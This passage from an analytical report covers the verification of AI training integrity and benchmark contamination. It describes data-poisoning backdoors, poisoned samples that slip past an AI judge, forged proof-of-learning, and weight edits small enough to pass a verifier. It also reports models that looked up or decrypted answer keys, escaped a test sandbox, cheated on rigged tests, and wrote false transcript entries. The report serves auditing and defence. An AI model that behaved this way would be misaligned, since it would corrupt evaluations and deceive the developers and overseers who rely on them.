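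The start date is hard to establish because several of the usual records were missing or unreliable. The colleagues allege that some of the code reset the dates on altered files. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned report from December 2024, adds that the changes were inside software containers that the team's version-control system did not track. The accusers' estimate of the duration also grew, from at least two months that were "currently traceable" in the anonymous testimony ChinaTalk reprinted in October 2024 to five months in the December report. They may have found older traces between the two accounts, but outsiders can't check.

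### How little poisoned data it takes

The colleagues describe interference that made training fail, so the team could tell that something was wrong. Someone planting a backdoor would try to make training look normal, and might need to add very little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how little poisoned data a backdoor requires in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025.

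The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger and then random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. They repeated each setup three times and trained 72 models in all, some on more or less text than is usual for their size.

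The backdoor was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. Larger models would have been much harder to poison if an attacker had needed to control a fixed share of the training data.

Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. The experiment did not test that broadly, since its largest model was small by current standards. Gibberish is also easy to teach. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code might need more examples, and it would have to survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data could weaken the backdoors.

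Data filters offer limited protection against poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker who needed 250 documents to get through would have to supply 250,000, which would still be less than 0.0003% of the data. An intruder who can write to the training data after filtering needs only 250.

Finding those documents afterwards can be even harder. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer. An AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. Comparing a training set with digests recorded before the access is better than searching it for suspicious text.

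### Proof-of-learning, step by step

Digests work well for data that should stay the same. They can't tell a developer whether a training run is going as it should, because the weights are supposed to change at every step and there is no fixed value to compare them with. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to help owners of stolen models prove that they had done the training, but the same evidence can reveal tampering. It works like this:

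1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
2. The developer also records which examples went into each step and in what order, with digests of the data and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.
3. A verifier checks the starting point. New weights should look like random draws from the stated distribution, and a model that began from an older one needs a proof for that model too.
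4. The verifier chooses some segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and reruns the *k* steps with the recorded data and settings.
5. It compares the resulting weights *W*′ with the next saved checkpoint *W*, and accepts the segment if ‖*W*′ − *W*‖ ≤ *δ*, where *δ* is the tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split large sums in different ways, and the tiny differences grow over thousands of steps. Jia and colleagues set the tolerance above the differences between honest reruns but well below the distance between two separately trained models.

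A smaller *k* means more checkpoints to store, but a larger *k* means each segment takes more compute to rerun and gives rounding differences more time to grow. For a model with 13 billion parameters, a checkpoint might take 16 bytes per parameter, or about 208 GB, including the extra numbers that the training software needs to resume. If the model trains for 130,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps takes about 27 terabytes, which is affordable. Saving one at every step, which Banerjee and Aarne consider as a way to keep a full history, takes about 27,000 terabytes.

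A successful rerun shows only that the recorded data and settings produce the recorded weights. If an intruder added 250 poisoned documents to the training set before the run and the record lists them, every segment will pass. So the verifier also needs a trusted copy of the data or its digests.

### How many segments to rerun

Rerunning everything costs as much as training the model again, so a verifier would normally choose segments at random. If it reruns a share *q* of them and an intruder altered *c*, the chance that it reruns at least one altered segment is about

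1 − (1 − *q*)^*c*

| Altered segments | 1% rerun | 10% rerun | 50% rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Random reruns are good at finding interference that went on for months, which would probably affect many segments, but poor at finding a single edit. If someone changes the weights in one checkpoint and training continues honestly from there, only the segment that ends at that checkpoint fails, because every later segment starts from the altered weights and can be reproduced from them. A verifier that reruns 1% of the segments will miss such an edit 99% of the time, and more often if the change is small enough to fit within the tolerance.

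A small edit might well fall within the verifier's tolerance. Suppose hardware differences move each of eight billion weights by 0.0005. The total distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) is then about 45. An edit to seven neurons like the one in Microsoft's Lazarus experiment, moving 86,016 weights by 0.05 each, would raise the distance only to about 47. A verifier with a tolerance of 50 would accept the edited checkpoint.

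If the developer knows when the intruder had access, it can rerun those segments of training instead of a random sample. Suppose a model cost $300 million to train over 90 days, and an intruder could write to the checkpoints for two of them. Rerunning those two days would cost about $6.7 million. If trusting a bad model would cost $100 million, then even a rerun that is certain to find any alteration is worth the money only when the chance of tampering is above about 7%. The rerun is too expensive at the 2% chance used in the earlier examples, but it is worth the money for a developer that has found an unexplained login to its checkpoint store.

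### Forged proofs

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a proof can be faked with far less computing than honest training, although Jia and colleagues had argued that faking one would take at least as much. The forger starts with the finished weights and invents a series of checkpoints leading up to them. The forger then makes small changes to the training examples until a training step on them appears to produce the next invented checkpoint.

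Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several inventors of proof-of-learning, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that some of the earlier forgeries failed if the verifier changed its settings. They then produced forgeries that needed less computation and worked across different settings. One weakness was that the original verifier checked the largest updates, on the assumption that a forger would need suspiciously large ones, so a forger who knew this could make those updates genuine and fake the rest. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

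The tolerance also lets a developer lie about the data. In a 2022 paper on machine unlearning, Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed that different batches of examples can produce nearly the same update, so a developer could claim to have trained on a batch it never used. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues disputed how much this proves. They found that the checkpoints they tested were provably impossible to forge if the weights had to match exactly, and that small errors grew into noticeable differences later in training. Their result suggests that exact reruns are much more valuable than approximate ones.

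The forgeries matter less if the developer commits to its record during training by sending an outsider a digest of each checkpoint and data batch. Zhang and colleagues' forger has to choose the history after seeing the final weights. An intruder who arrives later can't invent a new history without contradicting those digests.

### Checking which data a model saw

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud built on this idea in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer commits to a random seed before training, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. A forger then has much less freedom to choose convenient values afterwards.

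They also found a test that takes less compute than a rerun. A language model temporarily does better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen. A verifier can measure this advantage at each checkpoint. If the record lists certain documents for a segment but the checkpoint shows no advantage on them, the developer probably left them out or used something else. Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

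This test works best when a large part of a segment's data is false. If an intruder added 250 documents and changed nothing else, the model would show the expected advantage on nearly all the listed text. The test would probably miss the addition, since nobody would think to measure the advantage on documents that aren't in the record. An exact rerun would reveal the addition, because the extra documents would have changed the weights.

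### Making training exactly repeatable

If two machines can get identical results from the same training segment, the verifier can compare digests instead of allowing a tolerance, and will detect even a single altered weight. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh demonstrated this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The developer calculates with more digits than it needs and then rounds, which removes most of the differences between machines. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that two machines might round it in opposite directions, the developer records which way it rounded and the verifier rounds the same way. They reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA processor, but their language model, GPT-2, was small, with 117 million parameters.

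*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) fixes the order of the arithmetic instead, so that different processors give identical answers. A customer hires at least two companies to do the same training. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step at which they disagree, narrows the dispute to a single operation and recalculates only that operation. The customer gets the right result as long as one company is honest. Paying for the training twice is expensive, but the method would suit a developer that wanted to check a few suspicious segments on machines the intruder never reached.

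Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model generates much of its own training data. To rerun a segment, the verifier must get the model to write the same answers again. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The answers differed because the server changed the order of its arithmetic depending on how many requests it was handling at once. After they corrected this, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the test took roughly 60% longer. If the model also uses outside tools during training, as OpenAI's agents did, the developer must save every reply from those tools, since a website may answer differently next month.

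A verifier doesn't need to rerun any training if the developer can produce a mathematical proof that it carried out each step correctly. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built a system for this in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). A verifier could check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for a model with only 10 million parameters. At that speed, 130,000 steps would take more than three and a half years.

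Banerjee and Aarne's 2026 report still lists repeatable training as a problem that needs more research. They note that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering. A developer that can't yet repeat a whole run exactly can still save the run's seeds, data order and software versions, which take up almost no space and can't be recreated after an intrusion.

### Logs that an intruder can't rewrite

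All of these methods depend on a record that the intruder hasn't changed. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone altered a checkpoint, and that the log would show the change unless the intruder erased the entry. If intruders erase the entry 90% of the time, a clean log reduces the chance only to about 1.8%. The same problem affected some of the logs from July 2026, which were on a machine that the agents controlled.

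An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or delete old ones. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage hardware that can write each piece of data only once. Software can make changes evident in another way, by linking each entry to everything before it. If *H* is the function that computes digests, the log stores with each entry

*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Changing entry 500 changes *h*₅₀₀, which changes *h*₅₀₁ and every value after it. An intruder with full control can still rewrite the entry and recalculate the rest of the chain in seconds, so the developer needs to send the latest value to someone outside. Suppose the developer sends it to an auditor every hour, and an intruder breaks in at 3:30. The intruder can rewrite the whole log, but the new version won't match the value the auditor received at 3:00. Only the entries made since 3:00 are unprotected.

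The outside copy is a digest, typically 32 bytes long however many entries it covers, and it reveals practically nothing about the weights or data. A developer could safely give it to a regulator, a customer or even a competitor, as long as the recipient's systems don't share the developer's passwords or administrators.

Websites already depend on logs like this. In 2013, Laurie, Langley and Kasper published the design of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Entries are arranged in a Merkle tree, so the operator of a log of a million certificates can prove with about 20 digests that it has only added entries since yesterday. People who monitor the logs also need to compare what they receive, because a dishonest operator could show them different versions.

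An append-only log preserves any false entries written to it, so a machine separate from the one that runs the training should compute the digests where possible. The developer should also log the digest of every software library and data file at the start of each training job. At ByteDance, such a log would have shown a change to PyTorch the first time a job started with it. With hourly copies kept outside the team, the log would also have given the court a date for each altered file, which might have settled whether the tampering lasted ten days or five months.

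## Two sealed tests that were seen: FrontierMath and BrowseComp

A complete training log could also show whether a model trained on a test's questions, but developers seldom let outsiders see one. If a developer has had a copy of the test, outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's word and on patterns in the scores. This happened with FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for.

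BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. In 2026, a model found some of the test's own answers during the test. Anthropic had transcripts of the runs, so it could count the affected problems and correct the score. Nobody has been able to count the affected problems or correct the scores for FrontierMath.

### What OpenAI had, and when Epoch disclosed it

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced the math benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. It did not publish the problems, and the mathematicians who wrote them signed confidentiality agreements. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but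 did not mention that OpenAI had access to the problems.

In January 2025, after complaints on internet forums, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the statements and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which many of the mathematicians had not known about.

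Epoch later added a fourth tier of research-level problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact division for the first version of the benchmark, leaving out the few problems that Epoch published as samples:

| Part of the benchmark | Private problems | Statements OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

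Epoch held back the solutions to 53 problems in the lower tiers, and both the statements and solutions of 20 problems in Tier 4. Those 20 are the better holdout, because a company that has a problem's statement can pay a mathematician to solve it.

### A promise not to train

OpenAI had promised Epoch only verbally that it would not train models on the problems, and several critics wanted the promise in writing. One mathematician who had contributed problems doubted that a written promise would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept it, and developers sometimes train on test data without noticing. Another critic thought it would help a little, because a company that broke a written promise would run a greater legal risk if an employee spoke out.

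The promise also left other uses open. A commenter in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* asked whether OpenAI might have used the problems to check a process reward model, which grades the individual steps of another model's reasoning. A developer could also test dozens of small experimental models on the problems and keep whichever training method scored best. It would then have chosen its methods partly for their results on this test, without training on any of the problems.

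I think this second kind of use does less harm to the score than it might seem.

If the chosen methods make a model better at mathematics in general, it will also do better on problems that OpenAI has never seen, and the score is accurate. But competitors without access to the problems can't use them to tune their methods, so the comparison between companies is less fair.

Some critics wanted to discount o3's score until someone showed that it was clean, which amounts to a presumption of compromise. *bruce's Shortform* relays a reply from an OpenAI employee, who said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all" and had not trained on data derived from it or inspired by it. This went further than the promise to Epoch because it also ruled out indirect uses. A defender of OpenAI added that work on the benchmark had begun only around September 2024,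 which left little time to use it before o3 appeared in December.

Epoch's lead mathematician personally believed that the score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems that OpenAI had not seen. That holdout set was still unfinished at the time.

A denial alone, whoever makes it, does little to settle whether a company trained on a test. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that it did. If a guilty company would deny it 90% of the time and an innocent one always would, the denial lowers the sceptic's estimate only to about 18%.

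### What Epoch's own tests found

In April 2025, Epoch published its own result for o3, about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists ordinary explanations for the difference from OpenAI's figure, which many readers took as a sign that something was wrong. OpenAI might have used better software around the model, allowed it more computation, or tested it on a different set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

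The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole difference. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If Epoch's 290 problems included those 180, and o3 solved only the same 45, it would still have scored 15.5%. But the difference is poor evidence that o3 was trained on the test. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems, and a model that had memorised them should have reproduced them for Epoch as well.

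The holdout gives a more direct comparison. If a model is recalling solutions, it should do better on the problems whose solutions its developer had. The results for GPT-5 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and those for GPT-5.2 Pro from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*:

| OpenAI model | Tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solution | Solved where Epoch held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
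| GPT-5 Pro, at least once in two runs | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI saw "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. On the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as one would expect from a leak. Epoch reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant, but tests with holdouts of 20 or 53 problems can detect only a large effect.

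The Tier 4 results are less reassuring than they look, because the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty. If the 20 held-back problems are easier, a model could recall a few solutions to the other 28 and still score lower on the 28. Epoch could check this by testing models from companies that never had the problems. Suppose such a model solved 10% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% on the 28 would then look suspiciously high, even though it is far below its 55% on the 20. If the other model also solved 25% and 55%, the scores would give no reason to suspect that GPT-5.4 Pro had recalled solutions.

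These results also don't show that o3's score, which started the argument, was clean. They concern models that OpenAI released long after o3. If the company became more careful after the criticism of January 2025, its later scores would be clean whether or not o3's was.

Using a holdout also makes it less secret. To test GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the held-back questions passed through OpenAI's computers. The solutions did not, and OpenAI may not have kept the questions, but outsiders can't check that either. Epoch was more cautious with DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with public weights, which it ran on another company's servers for data security. It can do this only when someone other than the developer can host the model.

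### The corrected set of 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the new version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338, including 43 in Tier 4. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the revised benchmark.

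The errors could help show whether a model had seen the old answers. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that gives it has either seen the answer or made the same mistake as the problem's author. Epoch could search its old results for these wrong answers and check whether OpenAI's models gave more of them than other companies' models did.

There are small signs that the models were solving the problems rather than repeating known answers. Epoch found a mistake in the statement of one of its public sample problems, and several models had given the correct answer to the problem as written instead of the published answer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected set while the rankings stayed similar. If OpenAI's models had been repeating wrong official answers, the correction should have lowered their scores relative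 to other models'. This evidence is weak, though, because a model can lose a few points without changing its place in the ranking.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the first model to lead on the corrected set, scoring 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Anthropic did not have the access OpenAI had, so a model could evidently reach the top without it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 98% on Tier 4. Two of that tier's 43 problems are public, so this would mean 40 correct answers on the 41 private ones. If the score covers all 41, the model missed at most one held-back problem, so a leak can have added very little to the score. If Epoch still holds back some of the solutions, OpenAI also couldn't have established the score without Epoch.

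Epoch AI has since tried a test with no answer key to protect. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* (2026) describes 68 math problems that had no known solution as of August 2026. Models write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so the grader doesn't need to know the answer in advance. Epoch expects contamination to become a problem once people publish solutions and later models train on them.

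### BrowseComp and Claude Opus 4.6

BrowseComp is hard to keep sealed because a model needs the web to take it, and the answers can appear there. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on it before releasing the model in February 2026. The company already had a program that searched the transcripts for cheating. After improving the program, Anthropic checked the runs again and corrected the published scores on March 6, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026).

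The test has 1,266 problems. In the multi-agent runs, the improved program flagged 11 of them, or 0.9%. Anthropic attributed nine to the model's searches turning up answers that had leaked onto ordinary web pages, such as academic papers. In the other two, the model identified the test and decoded its published answer key.

Anthropic then blocked the pages with the leaks and reran the 11 problems. The model still solved eight, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it to 85.94%. The rerun seems fairer because it estimates how the model would have done without the leak, whereas marking every flagged answer wrong assumes that the model could not have solved any of them.

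Anthropic used the harsher method for the runs in which the model worked alone. The program found three cases that the earlier version had missed, and Anthropic marked them wrong without a rerun, so that score also fell by three problems, from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring of these configurations, so the others may still include a few answers that the model looked up.

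OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says the behaviour undermines the integrity of AI evaluation. The effect on this score was tiny, though the worry is reasonable for future tests. Even if the improved program caught only one case in three, there would have been 33 cases among the multi-agent runs. If the model could have solved eight of every 11 without help, the leaks would have added about nine correct answers, or 0.7 percentage points.

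Blocking a web page does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Opus 4.6 was trained on public web pages collected up to May 2025, so any answers that leaked before then could have entered its training data. A model that remembered an answer would not need to open the page, and its transcript could look like an ordinary successful search.

### Cheating in other transcripts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has also searched transcripts of its own tests for cheating. It found that some agents looked up published solutions to hacking challenges, and that others, when asked to fix a bug in a programming test, found newer versions of the code that already contained the fix.

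In its guidance, NIST counts a solution as cheating for measurement purposes if it violates the test designer's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood what it was doing. This definition is useful for correcting scores because a transcript can show what a model opened much more reliably than why the model opened it.

It also explains why similar behaviour can be cheating on one test and acceptable on another. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch allows models to look up mathematics papers, so the answer counts, although it may reflect skill at searching more than skill at research.

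NIST also describes how Scale AI caught models searching for the answers to test questions. When Scale blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the tests, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Like Anthropic's rerun, this comparison measures how much the answers had helped, which a count of suspicious transcripts can't do.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic found a way to detect cheating without interpreting transcripts. They altered common tests so that no honest solution could pass, so any model that passed must have cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

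In the summer of 2026, Frontier Security, a US testing company, gave a cybersecurity test to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that the model downloaded the test's files from GitHub and read the answer key instead of solving the task. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier had expected its set-up to prevent outside access.

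Callahan reported for the news site Forkast that Frontier blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while the UK AI Security Institute, whose test software Frontier was using, blamed Frontier's configuration. Frontier sells evaluations, so it has an interest in blaming the model. Whoever was at fault, the model read the answers, so those results can't count as evidence of its skill.

The answer key was also available to anyone who visited the site, so Moonshot could have trained on it without leaving any sign in Frontier's transcripts. Kimi K3 went looking for the answers, which suggests it had not memorised all of them, but it may have memorised some and looked up the rest.

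### What a transcript can prove

A transcript that shows a model opening the answer key is among the strongest evidence of exposure. It identifies which problem was exposed and when, and a second reader can check the finding. The tester can then remove the leak and rerun that problem. A holdout gives much less detail. If GPT-5.4 Pro had done far worse on the held-back problems, Epoch would have known that the model's score was too high, but not which answers to discard.

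A clean transcript is weaker evidence, partly because detection programs miss things, as the first version of Anthropic's did. Transcripts can also contain false entries, as some from OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Outsiders also depend on someone sharing what the transcripts show, and they know about the 11 BrowseComp problems because Anthropic chose to report them. The correction lowered Anthropic's score, which is a reason to believe it, but a company that found something more embarrassing could have kept quiet.

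No public record shows whether OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems, and a model's weights don't contain a readable list of the problems it was trained on. It is equally uncertain whether OpenAI trained on the CyberGym file that its agents copied into its research systems.

OpenAI could have made such a promise easier to check by giving an outsider digests of its training data as it trained o3. An auditor could later have searched that data for the FrontierMath problems. Such a search finds exact copies fairly reliably but can miss reworded problems.

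To check for indirect use, an auditor would instead need a record of who opened the problem files, when, and which models they tested. If Epoch had kept the only copy on its own server and made OpenAI send models or answers there for grading, Epoch would have had much of that record. It could have seen whether OpenAI tested a few finished models or hundreds of experimental ones.

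## Measuring whether a leaked test still works: GSM1k and SWE-bench Verified

The most direct way to measure how much exposure to a test raised a model's score is to write a second, equally hard test, keep it secret, and compare the model's scores on the two. Even a complete record of who opened the first test's files would not show the size of the increase. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used this method in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) to find out whether models had been trained on GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

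### How Scale AI built GSM1k

The new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. Paid annotators looked at three GSM8k problems of a given difficulty and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. They were not allowed to use language models. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the checks. The researchers dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8k, because models tend to struggle with bigger numbers.

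The comparison only works if the two tests are equally hard, so the researchers checked this in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- They gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The average was 4.07 for GSM8k and 4.36 for GSM1k.
- They tested two models trained on data from before GSM8k existed, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, and found little difference.

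The last check is weak for GPT-2 because its largest version solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either test. The timed test suggests GSM1k may be slightly easier than GSM8k, so a model with equal scores on both could still have gained a point or two from exposure.

### Which models did worse on the new problems

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
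| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 |

Zhang and colleagues tested more than 60 models, so a few would show a sizeable drop by chance. The pattern within families is more convincing, because almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new problems. The paper describes its significance tests as two-sided but reports one-sided p-values, so the results are a little weaker than they look. For example, Yi-34B-Chat's drop of 3.5 points has a reported p-value of 0.03, which would be 0.06 in a two-sided test.

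A model whose score drops may still be able to solve problems it hasn't memorized. Phi-2 lost about six points but still solved just over half of the new problems, which it could not have seen.

The best models of the time showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that seeing the answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a leaked test can still measure strong models fairly well while overstating the ability of weaker ones. But GPT-4o got 93% on GSM8k, so its score had little room to rise through exposure. A leak could matter much more on a test where the best models get half the questions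 right.

The gaps also depend on the prompt. When the researchers used different worked examples and a slightly different answer format, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from a gain of 3.1 points to a drop of 6.4. Its GSM8k score rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, so the first score probably reflected its formatting more than its arithmetic. Anyone who repeats this experiment should choose the prompts before seeing the scores.

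GSM1k cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per problem. That is cheap compared with a wrong decision about a valuable model, though problems for a research-level test would cost far more. A new test is also useful only for a limited time. To test commercial models, Scale had to send them the questions, so it held a few problems in reserve in case the others leaked that way. It promised to publish everything by June 2025. Scale AI's *Math*, the leaderboard that used GSM1k, has been marked as deprecated since January 2025, and the dataset now has a public page on Hugging Face (Scale AI's *gsm1k*). Anyone who wanted to run the comparison on a 2026 model would have to write new problems.

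### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a bug that somebody fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its own fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 tasks for faults.

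In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to stop too. Its reasons were faulty tests, which lower scores, and exposure of the benchmark, which raises them.

Faulty tests push scores down. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

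- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct fix did not need. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned, so many valid fixes failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. In one, the original programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the description covered only one.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

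The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, so it can't be assumed to hold for the other 362. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so models may have been approaching that limit. But that would not show whether they had seen the answers. The maintainers could fix the faulty tests by rewriting them.

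Exposure to a test raises a model's scores on it. OpenAI first noticed signs of exposure when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the correct guess that Django added this parameter around version 4.1.

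The two problems make each other worse, because a test that requires an unstated name fails a model that works only from the description and passes one that remembers the original fix. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark, more than the total improvement over the previous six months.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over as many as 15 turns, to see what they remembered. GPT-5 knew the answers, so a second model checked that it had not given too much away. OpenAI published one example from each model, and they aren't equally strong:

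- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier. It produced details of the description and the exact change to the code, which would be very hard to do without having seen the fix.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a description, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Most of the fix follows from that hint, but the model also knew that the real fix checked for a missing password.
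- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. The fix had deleted those lines, so they were in the project before it. The model could have learned them from an old copy of the project without ever seeing the solution.

OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It didn't report what share of the tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can use the audit to correct a published score. The audit is a good reason to stop using SWE-bench Verified to measure small differences between leading models, but it doesn't show that most of the progress since 2024 came from memorization.

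The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI may also have had a strategic reason for dropping the benchmark, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better. Anthropic kept the benchmark but reported its main results differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and leaving out the flagged problems.

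OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. It later reported that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models improved quickly in that period, but these tasks are public too, and we can't tell from the rise alone how much of it came from memorization.

### How much exposure raised the SWE-bench scores

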